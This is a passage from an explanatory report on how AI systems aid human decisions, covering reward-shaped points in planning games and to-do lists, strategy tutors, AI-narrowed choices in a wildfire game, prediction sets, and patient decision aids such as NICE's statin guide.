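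The example shows why. The person who works goes on to collect the 10, and the task then ends in a state worth 0, so the added reward for that last step is 0 − 10 = −10. The added rewards total 2 − 10 = −8 for working and also −8 for watching the video. The true totals of 8 and 1 become 0 and −7, which are still 7 apart. In a longer plan, each state's number is added when the person arrives and subtracted when they leave, so only the starting state's number remains, and it is the same for every plan.

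The theorem holds for any Φ, even a poorly chosen one. Setting Φ equal to V∗ makes the best action look best to someone who looks only one step ahead.

### The flight game

Lieder and Griffiths tested the method on a game adapted from the planning task of Huys and colleagues, in which people tend to stop considering a plan once it leads to a large loss. Players flew a plane between six cities. In each city they chose between two flights with known profits or losses, and after each flight the round had a one-in-six chance of ending.

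The best route was a loop of four flights with payoffs of +140, −30, −70 and −30, for a profit of 10 per lap. To stay on it, a player in Williamsville had to take the flight that lost 70 instead of the one that lost 30. Most players without help avoided the larger loss.

With the optimal added rewards, the map showed +2 for the best flight out of every city and 0 or less for the other one. The researchers had shifted all the figures by a constant, which doesn't alter the best plan in this game. In Williamsville, the −70 became +2 and the −30 became −12. The researchers still scored players by the original profits and losses. The median player lost 18.75 points per round without help and gained 5.00 with the optimal added rewards. The helped players also decided faster, in 1.14 seconds instead of 1.72.

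Perfect play would have averaged about 9 points per round. In this report's terms, the result is augmentation but not complementarity, because the computer would have done even better by flying the plane itself.

Another group saw added rewards that satisfied the theorem but used a rough substitute for V∗, based on the number of flights to the most profitable city. Its median was −5.00, better than no help but worse than the optimal rewards. A further group got a bonus of 50 for each flight that brought the plane nearer to that city and no penalty for flying away from it, much like the fitness app. This group's median was −21.25. The bonus drew players into a loop of three flights whose profits and losses cancel out, and in one city their choices got worse with practice. They decided just as quickly as the players with good numbers.

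### One sum too many

In a second experiment, with about 80 people per group, the researchers divided the profits and losses by ten and showed the added rewards as stars. One version printed the stars next to the money, so a player in Williamsville saw −$7 and 7.9 stars for one flight, and −$3 and 2.6 stars for the other. The instructions said that the flight with the higher sum was more profitable in the long run. Here the sums were 0.9 and −0.4, so the first flight was better.

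That help did not reliably reduce losses. The median player lost $0.50 per round, compared with $0.73 for players with no stars. When the stars showed the sum itself, the median player made $0.17. The computer did all the planning in both versions, but in the first, people still had to do the addition before every flight.

In the version that worked, though, players also got a tip that they would earn the most by always choosing the flight with more stars, which is very close to a recommendation. They could follow it without understanding why a loss of $7 was worth taking, so their better scores don't show that their judgement had improved.

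### To-do lists

A to-do list is a more natural use for the method than a flight game, because the person still has to do the work whatever the computer calculates. Lieder's team recruited 120 people online, of whom 111 opened an account on a to-do list website. Each list had five daunting writing assignments, and anyone who finished all five within ten days earned a $20 bonus. The state in the computer's model was the set of assignments already done. The model included a penalty for each assignment, based on an earlier survey of how burdensome people found it. An assignment's points reflected how much closer it brought the worker to the bonus, so harder assignments earned more.

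Of the 54 people who saw these points, 46 (85%) finished everything, compared with 32 of the 57 people (56%) in the comparison groups. Some of those 57 had a plain list, and others had a list that gave every task the same number of points. People did about equally well with either list, so the mere presence of points doesn't explain the gain. The psychologist Mike Oaksford, who had no part in the work, told Scientific American that the difference was "quite impressive".

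Nearly all of the points' effect was in getting people to finish a first assignment. The points raised the share who did so from 60% to 87%. About 95% of those who finished one went on to finish all five, with or without the points.

This suggests that short look-ahead wasn't the problem, since everyone knew about the $20 when they signed up. The points probably helped people act on something they already knew, which is useful but different from the help in the flight game. The display may also have mattered. In the helped group, 24 of the 26 people who saw their points as dollars finished, compared with 22 of the 28 who saw ordinary points, though that difference could be chance.

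A further study tested whether the points help people set priorities. The list now had ten assignments in two projects that took about the same amount of work, but one project paid $20 and the other $1. Among people who saw no points, 33% did some work on the $1 project. Points based only on the length of each task rewarded both projects equally, and 42% of the people who saw those points worked on the $1 project. The optimal points were negative for the $1 project, and only 11% of the people who saw them worked on it.

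However, 35% of people finished the $20 project without points and 42% did with the optimal ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The points kept people away from nearly worthless work, but there was no clear evidence that they led people to finish more of the valuable work.

The calculation also becomes unmanageable as lists grow. Five tasks, each either done or not done, have 32 possible states, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning*, dealt with this by planning in layers, starting with a person's goals and working down to the tasks within each. Their program could handle nine goals with 576 tasks in total, and they checked its points against exact values in a variety of test cases. Those checks tested whether the points were calculated accurately, not whether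 people with 576 tasks would be better off.

### Teaching people how to plan

Points help only while a computer supplies them. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried to teach people a way of planning they could use on their own.

In their game, a spider sits at the centre of a web, and the player moves it three steps outwards, collecting a hidden reward at each stop. Before moving, the player can pay $1 a click to see what any location holds. The clicks stand in for thoughts, so they show which consequences a player considers, in what order, and when the player stops planning. Rewards one step away range from −$4 to $4, and those two steps away from −$8 to $8. Each location at the edge holds −$48, −$24, $24 or $48, with equal probability.

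The player gains more by looking first at the edge than one step from the centre, though a click costs $1 in either place. Before any clicks, every path is worth $0 on average. A click at the edge has one chance in four of revealing $48 and one in four of revealing $24, and if it reveals a loss, the player can go somewhere else. The click therefore improves the expected result by (48 + 24) ÷ 4 = $18. A click one step from the centre can reveal $4 or $2 with the same chances, so it improves the expected result by only $1.50.

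Callaway and colleagues used a computer to find the best strategy for the whole game by treating planning as a Markov decision process. The states are what the player knows so far, the actions are clicks, and the reward is the payoff of the chosen path minus the fees. This is the standard of resource rationality, with dollars in place of mental effort. The best strategy starts at the edge. If a click reveals $48, the player should go there without looking at anything on the way. If the player has checked the whole edge and two locations tie for best, the player should work backwards from them.

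The researchers' tutor used this solution to evaluate every click. After a poor click, it highlighted the locations that were worth clicking and made the player wait. The more long-term value the click had given up, the longer the wait, and a player who set off without planning waited about 42 seconds. A second group got feedback on their moves instead, such as being told they should have gone left, with similar delays. A third group practised with no feedback.

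After ten practice rounds, everyone played 20 rounds without help. On a scale where 0 means choosing paths at random and 100 means playing the best strategy, people with feedback on their planning scored 94.4. People with no feedback scored 77.0, and people with feedback on their moves scored 73.5.

Correct advice about moves did not help, possibly because the tutor based it on every reward in the web, including those the player hadn't seen. A player who searched sensibly could still get a penalty through bad luck, while one who guessed could avoid it. The rewards also changed every round, so knowing the right direction in one web was useless in the next. The tutor's feedback on clicks taught players to start at the edge, a habit that carried over to new webs. People who had received this feedback started there in 98% of the test rounds, compared with 66% for people without feedback, and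 this habit accounted for the whole gain in score.

### How far the lesson carries

Callaway and colleagues then tested whether people could use the strategy elsewhere. The table gives the average scores on the same scale.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight game, same day | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
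| Five-step flight game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The five-step game had a different story, more expensive clicks and a longer path, but the largest rewards were still at the end. The tutor's advantage carried over to this game and was still present 24 hours later.

The road trip was a harder test. People looked up hotel prices by typing the names of cities into a search engine, which took time. The trip had to end in a city with an airport, where prices varied most, so it was again best to check the final stop first. People trained by the tutor did so in 46% of the trips, and people without feedback in 39%. The tutor's advantage over feedback on moves was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had also just asked everyone how the lesson of the spider game might apply to a road trip. People don't get such a prompt in real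 life, so the researchers think even this modest effect is probably an upper limit.

People seem to have learned the rule without learning when to apply it. In another experiment, they went on using the strategy in a setting where it had no particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues think this problem should be solved before such tutors go into real use. The waiting and the highlighted answers also improved scores only when combined.

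Longer problems are harder for the computer as well as the player, because the time needed to find the best strategy grows exponentially with the number of locations. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) splits the search into choosing a destination and then planning a path to it. Demonstrations of the resulting strategies improved people's play in tasks that required up to eight steps of planning, where earlier methods had not helped.

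### Instructions written by a computer

If a strategy doesn't carry over easily from a game, the computer can describe it to people as they decide. Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids*, built a system that writes such descriptions. One program finds the best strategy for a model of the decision. Another condenses examples of that strategy into a logical formula, and a third turns the formula into ordered steps. A dictionary then replaces the symbols with ordinary words such as "hotel". The researchers themselves compiled the dictionary and chose the wording that volunteers followed best.

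The ordered steps improved on the group's earlier flowcharts, which made people propose a click and then check whether it was allowed. In a test with 42 people, those given steps followed the strategy in 85% of their clicks and took 21 seconds per round, compared with 69% and 32 seconds for those given a flowchart.

The main experiment gave 109 people two tasks. In one, they chose among three mortgages, each with one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five years and a third for the 25 years after that. All nine rates were hidden, and people could reveal only three. Half of the participants saw an instruction that began, "Click the most long-term interest rates that you have not clicked yet." They chose the cheapest mortgage 81% of the time, compared with 47% for people without the instruction and 33% for random guessing. In the other task, a road trip, similar advice raised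 the average score from 237 to 276, although only about half of people's lookups followed the advice.

The instruction shows people where to look but leaves the choice to them, so they have to do more than people who saw the stars in the flight game. Becker and colleagues still couldn't tell whether people understood why the later rates mattered or just followed the on-screen instruction, because they didn't test anyone afterwards without it.

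### When the model is wrong

In all these games the computer's model was correct, because the researchers had written the rules. In real decisions the model may be wrong. In the mortgage task, the loan with falling rates was always the cheapest. But a borrower who expects to sell the house after five years should ignore the last 25 years of rates, and anyone following the instruction would look at those rates first.

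The shaping theorem protects against this only when a person thinks the whole plan through. Suppose that, in the choice between working and watching a video again, the client has cancelled the project, so working now leads to nothing. The computer has no record of this and still shows 0 for working and −7 for the video. A person who thinks the whole plan through will see that working leads to a further step with an adjusted reward of −10, because the payment that should have offset it isn't coming, and will correctly choose the video. The theorem still holds, because the computer's error doesn't change which plan is best. But a person who looks only one step ahead, whom the method is meant to help, will choose to work.

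The theorem also takes the original rewards as given. In the experiments, the researchers set these rewards in dollars and points. Someone with a real to-do list has to tell the program what finishing a novel is worth compared with visiting a parent, and no calculation can supply that figure. If it is wrong, the program's points will still steer the person efficiently, but towards the wrong thing.

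Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that optimal points require perfect knowledge of the situation and the person's preferences. They suggest using an approximate V∗ where that knowledge is missing. The flight game gives some idea of how well an approximation works, since players with approximate numbers did better than players with none but still lost money. Becker and colleagues point to newer methods for finding strategies that tolerate some errors in the model.

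### Tests in daily life

In *Gamification of Behavior Change*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues tried the method on a real habit. Their chatbot encouraged people to drink water at a set moment each day, such as the first bite of lunch. In their model, a habit has a strength between 0 and 1. Each success closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, and each miss removes a tenth of the strength. A success earned 13 points multiplied by that gap, so people earned the most for a success when the habit was weakest. Someone who had drunk the water on two of the previous seven days started at a strength of 2/7 and would earn 9 points for the next success or lose 4 for a miss.

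The trial recruited 132 people. Over 21 days, those who received points reported drinking the water on 14.7 days on average. People who got reminders and encouraging messages without points averaged 11.6 days, as did people who only reported what they did. Once the daily contact ended, the difference was no longer reliable. People in all three groups had gone from about two days a week before the trial to about five. Fewer than 30 people per group supplied complete data, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting effect. The researchers also didn't compare their points with a simpler scheme, such as 5 points every time, so the gain may have had little to do with V∗.

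*Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work* (Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues, 2024) reports a 12-day randomized trial of a program that helps people concentrate. Users named a task and the software it required. They lost 2.5 points when they drifted to something else and another 1.3 for every seven seconds they stayed there, and they gained 1 point when they came back. People with this feedback had an average focus score of 300, compared with 126 for people who used the program without it. The effect was very large, and the people with feedback also rated themselves more productive. But the score came from the same points the program awarded, and it measured which windows people had open, so scrolling aimlessly through the right document counted as focus.

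Of the 235 people who signed up, only 127 provided data at every stage, though most of the others left before using the program. Each participant also set a longer-term goal at the start. The people who received feedback made no more progress towards those goals than the others did. Their average was slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants used the program for only six days, which may have been too short to show progress on goals such as finishing a paper or "To be a better version of myself".

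## A wildfire game in which AI narrows the choices

Lieder's points showed people how good each option was and left every option open. A computer can also remove the options it rates worst and make people choose from the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game about fighting a forest fire. People who chose from the shortened lists did about 30% better than people playing alone. They also did slightly better than the AI that shortened the lists, although that AI played much better than people did alone. The wildfire game is therefore an example of complementarity, unlike the flight game.

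### How the game works

The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. Each turn, fire can spread from a burning tile to its healthy neighbours, and it spreads more easily to tiles with more trees. A tile with five trees has a 50% chance of catching fire from each burning neighbour, so with two burning neighbours its chance is 75%. A fire goes out by itself after three turns, and a burnt tile can't burn again. Each turn the player immediately extinguishes one burning tile with water. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

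Nobody can calculate the exact long-term value of each move because the grid has too many possible states. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ if every tile is healthy, burning or burnt, even before counting the trees. The researchers instead trained a neural network on 150,000 simulated games to estimate the value. For each burning tile, it estimates how much more forest will catch fire if the player puts water there and plays as well as possible afterwards.

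### Removing the weaker options

The system converts these estimates to scores between 0 and 1. It then keeps every tile whose score is within a set distance of the best one and removes the others. The researchers call this distance ε (epsilon) and the tiles that remain an action set. Here is an invented example with five burning tiles:

| Burning tile | Estimated further losses | Score | Allowed at ε = 0.10 | Allowed at ε = 0.40 |
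|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0 tiles | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 20.4 tiles | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 20.8 tiles | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 23.5 tiles | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| E | 30.0 tiles | 0.00 | No | No |

At ε = 0.10, the player chooses among A, B and C, which the AI rates as nearly equal. At ε = 0.40, the player can also choose D. An ε of 0 would leave only A, so the AI would in effect be playing the game, and an ε of 1 would allow all five tiles. The number of available tiles also varies from turn to turn with the AI's scores. If B and C had scored 0.70, an ε of 0.10 would have left only A. Removed tiles appear faded on the screen, and players can't select them.

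The real system also adds a small random amount to every score except the best. The amount is usually below 0.01 and hardly ever above 0.03. At ε = 0.10, a tile that scores 0.89 therefore gets onto the list about one time in three. The randomness helps the researchers find a good ε, though it doesn't help the player. A tiny change in ε could otherwise add or remove a tile in many positions and make average results jump. Because the randomness makes average results change gradually, games played at one value of ε are informative about nearby values.

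### Finding the best ε

Players can't correct the AI's mistakes if only one tile is permitted, and permitting every tile does nothing to prevent their own. A value in between can remove the moves that the AI rates as much worse, where it is probably right, and let players choose among moves it rates similarly. In the example, the AI rates A only 0.4 of a tile better than B, so it could easily be wrong about which is better.

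The search for the best ε starts by splitting the range from 0 to 1 in half. People play a few games at the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. If the average result at one midpoint is far worse than at the other, the search drops that half. It then splits each remaining part in half and repeats the process, with more games at each new midpoint because the differences are harder to detect. Since the range includes both extremes, the best ε should do at least as well on average as the person or the AI alone, but it isn't guaranteed to do better.

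The researchers ran the search on recorded results from games people had already played at about 40 values of ε. The search found the best value, and for the same number of games it came closer to the best result than a method that divided the games evenly across the range. But one successful run was allowed 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played, so it must have used some results more than once. Tuning ε for a real task could take a great many trials.

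### Results

The researchers recruited 1,600 people online. Each completed a tutorial and a short test of the rules, then played 10 games, for 16,000 games in all.

People did best when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12. At the best setting, they lost on average 29.65% less forest than people playing alone and 2.31% less than the AI alone. For example, if people playing alone lost 50 tiles, people using the system would lose about 35 and the AI alone about 36. Letting the AI play by itself would therefore have achieved nearly all of the improvement.

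Several values of ε gave better results than either the person or the AI alone. But at ε = 1, people played without help and did much worse than the AI. So at some point above 0.12, the extra freedom made people using the system do worse than the AI alone.

The 2% gain over the AI is statistically significant, but the researchers picked the best range of ε from the same games they used to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. They also didn't test whether a simple rule, such as always choosing the permitted tile next to the most trees, could replace the person. If it could, the gain would reflect a weakness in this AI more than a human contribution.

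In the researchers' general model, people have information that the AI lacks. A doctor, for instance, talks with the patient, while the AI has only the record. But in the wildfire game, the AI received the state of the game, so the players had no obvious private information. The players' advantage probably came from errors in the network's estimates, and a better network might have removed that advantage. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* that if the person knows nothing extra, one can argue that complementarity isn't worth pursuing.

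### Prediction sets

The idea of a binding shortlist comes from classification, the task of putting things into the right category, where the shortlist is called a prediction set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked 2,751 people to sort 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as chair, dog and truck. People working alone were right 76% of the time, and an image-recognition program about 85%.

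The program scored every category, and people saw a list of only those that scored above a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off with a method called conformal prediction. They ran the program on photographs whose categories they knew, then picked a cut-off that kept the right category on the list at a target rate, such as 95% of the time. A higher target rate requires a lower cut-off, which makes the lists longer.

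In the strict version, people had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and give a different answer. People were more accurate with the strict version at all the settings that worked reasonably well. The lenient version let them answer correctly even when the list left out the right answer, but they did so less often than they answered wrongly when the list included it.

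### Compared with advice people can ignore

Most decision support leaves people free to reject it. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025), for example, uses an algorithm to extract short tips from records of earlier decisions, and people can follow or ignore the tips.

If the wildfire system had recommended only tile A, a player could have beaten the AI only by rejecting its advice mainly when it was wrong, which is hard for someone who plays worse than the AI. The shortlist makes wrongly rejecting A less harmful, because the player can only pick another tile that the AI rates almost as highly.

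But the wildfire study didn't include a group that received recommendations, or one that could choose tiles outside the list. The evidence that a binding list works better than an optional one therefore comes from the photograph task, where people had no special knowledge. A firefighter who knows that a road is blocked might make much better use of an "Other" button.

### Each option takes effort to judge

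A longer list is more likely to include the best option, but it also gives people more to think about. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this effort for an AI assistant that proposes one change at a time, such as an edit to a program. The user accepts or rejects each proposal, and the user's decision depends on

value gained − cost of judging the proposal.

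In the model, larger changes take more effort to judge. In the simulations, the effort rises with the square of the distance between the current version and the proposed one. Suppose the effort is half the distance squared. A change worth 4 points at a distance of 2 takes 2 points of effort to judge, which leaves a gain of 2. A change worth 6 points at a distance of 4 takes 8 points of effort, which leaves a loss of 2. At a typical setting of the model, the user accepts the smaller change 88% of the time and the larger one only 12%, even though the larger one is worth more before effort is counted.

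Zhu and colleagues then built an assistant that learns how hard a user finds it to judge proposals and plans its proposals accordingly. When judging was hard, simulated users reached their goal in 51.5% of runs with this assistant, compared with 21.5% with one that also learned about the user but didn't plan ahead. When judging was easy, the assistant had no advantage. The results depend on people behaving like the model, which the researchers didn't test with real participants.

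The model doesn't cover lists, but it could easily be extended to them. If a player examines permitted tiles one at a time, each extra tile takes more effort, even if the player ends up rejecting it. By the standard of resource rationality, a tile belongs on the list only if the chance that it will improve the choice is worth that effort. A player who satisfices may also stop before reaching it.

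The photographs provide some evidence from real people. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were less accurate with longer lists, even when the right answer was on them, except on easy images. Part of this is chance, since a guess is right half the time with two options and one time in eight with eight. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the difference was due to effort.

### When the right option is missing

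De Toni and colleagues give an example in which the best list leaves out the AI's top choice. Suppose a patient has one of three diagnoses, A, B or C, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the patient has A, the doctor guesses and is right a third of the time. When the patient has B or C, she is right 60% of the time and says A the other 40%, so she never confuses B with C.

With all three diagnoses on the list, she is right 49% of the time. If the system removes A, she correctly diagnoses every patient with B or C, so she is right 60% of the time. But she now misdiagnoses every patient with A. Without help, she would have correctly diagnosed a third of them, or about 13% of all her patients.

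The example also shows that the best list depends on the mistakes a person tends to make. The wildfire system uses only the AI's ranking and always keeps the AI's first choice, so it could never produce the best list for the doctor.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses the term "counterfactual harm" for cases in which a person would have been right alone but gets the answer wrong with the system. Overreliance leads to the same loss, but a person who must choose from the system's list can't avoid it by being more careful.

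The researchers estimated how often the system causes harm by taking answers that people had given without help and counting the correct ones it would have removed. This count is exact only if a shorter list never makes someone miss a correct answer that is still on it. No experiment can confirm this, because nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the list. On the photographs, every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy caused harm in more than 1% of cases.

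A designer can therefore limit the harm by accepting lower average accuracy. How much accuracy to give up is partly an ethical question, because the list helps some people and harms others. The researchers also treated all errors as equally bad, which would be a poor assumption in medicine.

### Freedom and real fires

People already accept some restrictions of this kind. De Toni and colleagues mention automated systems in aircraft that stop pilots from taking certain actions. Restrictions are easiest to defend when everyone agrees on the goal, as they do in the wildfire game, where every healthy tile is worth one point. In a real fire, the area represented by one tile might contain a village. If the AI counts only trees, it could rule out the action that would save the village, and the fire chief could not choose it.

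The AI also learned from a simulator that followed the same rules as the game. Nobody has such a simulator for real fires, so the AI's scores would be less reliable and its list would probably leave out the right move more often. But fire crews have information that the AI lacks, so they could contribute more than the players did. Both differences are reasons to use a larger ε, or to let experienced people override the list.

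Some evidence comes from medicine, though it concerns single judgements. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez cite a study of a Google tool that uses photographs and the patient's history to show doctors and nurses a set of possible skin conditions. The tool improved their diagnoses in one in every eight to ten cases.

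## Decision aids for patients

In the wildfire game, every healthy tile was worth one point, so the AI could rank the moves. Many medical choices have no agreed score. Two people with the same risk of a heart attack can disagree about whether lowering it a little is worth taking a pill every day for years, and neither is making a mistake. A patient decision aid is a pamphlet, video or website for choices like this.

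In *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical research, describes what an aid contains. The aid states the decision, sets out the benefits and harms of each option, including leaving things as they are, and helps people work out which benefits and harms matter most to them. Patients still discuss the choice with a clinician.

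### An aid about statins

A typical decision aid is NICE's *Should I take a statin?*, which covers statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, published it in 2023 for people who have never had heart disease or a stroke.

A clinician first uses a calculator called QRISK to estimate the patient's chance of getting heart disease or having a stroke in the next ten years. The aid explains a risk of 20% in two ways. Among 100 people with that risk, about 20 will become ill. The patient can also imagine 100 possible futures, 20 of which include heart disease or a stroke, though nobody can say which one will happen.

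NICE worked out the effect of a statin beforehand for eight levels of risk. Here are four of them, for every 100 people who take the drug for ten years:

| Risk without a statin | Stay well, and would have anyway | Stay well because of the statin | Become ill despite the statin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| 20% | 80 | 7 | 13 |
| 30% | 70 | 11 | 19 |
| 40% | 60 | 15 | 25 |

The aid shows the harms in the same way. Of 100 people who take a statin, about 26 get muscle pain that they would have had anyway, and 2 get it because of the drug. About 4 would develop type 2 diabetes anyway, and 1 develops it because of the drug. Without this split, a reader could easily blame the statin for all 28 cases of muscle pain.

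A person at 40% risk stands to gain nearly four times as much as a person at 10%, for roughly the same chance of muscle pain. The aid leaves patients to weigh the risk of a stroke against possible muscle pain and a daily tablet. The difference in timing makes this harder, because the benefits build up over ten years, while muscle pain tends to start in the first.

At the end of the aid, patients report whether they feel sure of their choice, know the benefits and risks, are clear about which matter most to them, and have enough support. In *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care*, Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed aid for people considering a knee replacement. Patients rate how much lasting pain relief they want, how ready they are to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they will accept.

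### What 209 trials found

*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the latest Cochrane review on the subject, covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement. The trials compared aids with usual care, and the reviewers rated their certainty in each main result.

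| Outcome | With an aid, compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a knowledge test | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| People with an accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as many | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about their own values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 | High |
| People who left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many | 21 | High |
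| People whose choice matched their informed values | 1.75 times as many | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 22 | High |

The two rows about feeling uninformed and unclear come from a questionnaire on decisional conflict, or how unsure people feel about a choice and why. As a hypothetical example of what the ratios mean, if 40 in 100 patients made a matching choice under usual care, 70 would do so with an aid.

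Consultations were 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used a decision aid with the patient. When patients used the aid beforehand, consultations were about three minutes shorter on average, but those trials included only 420 people and the difference could be due to chance.

These are good results, but the aids were sometimes compared with weak alternatives. "Usual care" included general information, information about a different topic and no information. Aids show less benefit when compared with good counselling. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, average decisional conflict fell from 57 to 10 among patients who had counselling alone and from 43 to 9 among those who also had an aid. The aid made no difference once the researchers adjusted for other factors. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*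 found no advantage over good standard information, and women in both groups already felt well informed.

The evidence for decision aids can also be weaker for a particular decision than the evidence for decision aids overall suggests. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* pooled 19 trials and rated the evidence on how the aids affected men's knowledge as low-quality. The aids had no clear effect on whether men chose to be screened.

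### Do patients end up healthier?

Jordan points out in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?* (2024) that none of the trials in the Cochrane review measured "preference-linked health outcomes", meaning the results that a patient's own priorities make important. If someone chooses surgery to be free of pain, for example, the relevant outcome is whether the pain goes away. The review also had too little evidence on whether people stick to the treatment they choose.

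Some trials have measured wellbeing more generally. In *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making*, hospitals introduced decision aids for patients with severe heart failure who were considering a permanent heart pump. With the aids, patients knew more and made choices that fitted their values better, but their quality of life, depression and regret were no different.

A decision aid can be good without improving average health. If someone understands the figures and turns down a statin, they accept a higher risk of a heart attack, but the aid has still worked. If aids were judged only by their effect on health, the best one would be whichever led the most people to accept treatment. The case for aids therefore depends heavily on whether people who use them choose what they value, which researchers find hard to measure.

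### Measuring whether a choice matches a patient's values

The Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, a commonly used questionnaire, counts a choice as informed if the person knows the relevant facts and acts in line with their attitude to the treatment. *Preparing parents to make an informed choice about antibiotic use* used similar measures in a trial with 120 parents, covering their knowledge of antibiotics for children's infections, their attitude to them, and whether they intended to use them next time. A parent who knows the facts, dislikes antibiotics and plans to avoid them counts as making an informed choice. But an attitude to antibiotics is close to an intention, so agreement between the two is a fairly weak test.

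Other researchers ask patients to rate the importance of underlying goals, such as pain relief or a short recovery, then work out which option fits those ratings and check whether the patient chose it. But a match is hard to interpret if the aid has already used the same ratings to suggest an option. Suppose a woman rates pain relief 9 out of 10 and avoiding surgery 3, the aid shows her that her answers point to surgery, and she chooses surgery. The researchers would record a match whether the exercise helped her see what she wanted or she just followed the suggestion.

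*Clarifying Values*, a review of values clarification exercises, found that they improve the match between patients' values and their choices. It suggests that the more mathematical exercises may appear to work better because they show people how the options line up with their stated values. An exercise with a fixed list of goals can leave out the one that matters to a patient, such as being fit enough to care for a husband.

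*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) reports results that fit this worry. The exercise improved the measured match between patients' values and their choices, but patients felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted. People may still choose better without feeling clearer, though.

Patients' ratings of their goals may be a poor guide to which treatment they want. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* reports a survey of about 800 patients in family practices about care at the end of life. The typical patient gave 10 out of 10 both to living as long as possible and to being as comfortable as possible, although treatment that prolongs life often causes discomfort. The ratings barely predicted which treatments people preferred, and when someone rates every goal as vital, almost any choice can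 count as matching their values.

According to *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, researchers have not settled on a standard method. *Are We Improving?* examined 273 measures from 49 trials of decision aids. Only 12 of the measures covered the match between patients' values and their choices. The trials gave evidence of reliability for 23% of the measures, and evidence that the measure captures what it is supposed to (validity) for 6%.

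The 1.75 in the Cochrane table is probably the least reliable of its large effects. Cochrane rates its certainty as moderate because it comes from only about a tenth of the trials, and part of it may reflect people being consistent with answers they had just given. The gains in knowledge don't have this second problem, because knowledge tests have right answers.

### How to show the odds

Psychologists call counts such as "7 in 100 people" natural frequencies. People make fewer errors on some probability puzzles when the wording uses frequencies, so counts may well help patients too. The Cochrane trials can't show how much counts help, because the trials compared whole aids with usual care and did not isolate the format of the numbers.

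Counts would be especially useful for screening tests, which have the same structure as the cab problem. To interpret a positive result, a man needs to know how rare the cancer is and how often the test is wrong. The prostate screening aids typically left out the accuracy of the tests.

Even correct counts can sway patients, depending on how they are presented. Another aid, *Should I Take Statins?*, states that among 100 people at average risk, ten have a heart attack without a statin and eight with one. It adds that 98 people experienced "NO BENEFIT". By the same reasoning, NICE could have written that 93 of its 100 patients at 20% risk get no benefit, or that the drug cuts their risk by 35%. Both statements follow from the same row of the table, but they would probably give readers very different impressions.

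*Middle ear infection*, from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, shows parents deciding about antibiotics what happens to 100 children with and without them. After two or three days without antibiotics, 84 are free of pain and 16 are not. With antibiotics, 89 are free of pain and 11 are not. Vomiting, diarrhoea or a rash affects 20 children without antibiotics and 27 with them. On average, antibiotics shorten the earache by 12 hours.

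That aid lists "not taking antibiotics" as the first of two options. An aid that began with a choice of antibiotic would already have settled the main question, which is whether to take one at all. Language models have been weak at explaining the option of no treatment. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, clinicians from several professions rated ChatGPT's advice on lymphedema, a condition that causes swelling. They gave it an average of 6.8 for explaining the benefits of treatment and 3.5 for explaining what happens without treatment.

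### Predictions for one patient

NICE's aid sorts people into eight levels of risk. A computer can make the forecast more personal. The knee aid that Jayakumar and colleagues tested uses a machine-learning program, though not a language model, trained on data from more than 700,000 people who had a knee replacement. It uses the patient's age, weight, other illnesses and current knee function to estimate the chances of a worthwhile improvement and of complications. When it compared a patient who benefited with one who didn't, it gave the patient who benefited the higher chance of benefit 77% of the time.

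The trial had 201 patients at one American clinic. Half received educational material, the exercise about their preferences and the personal forecast. The others received only the educational material.

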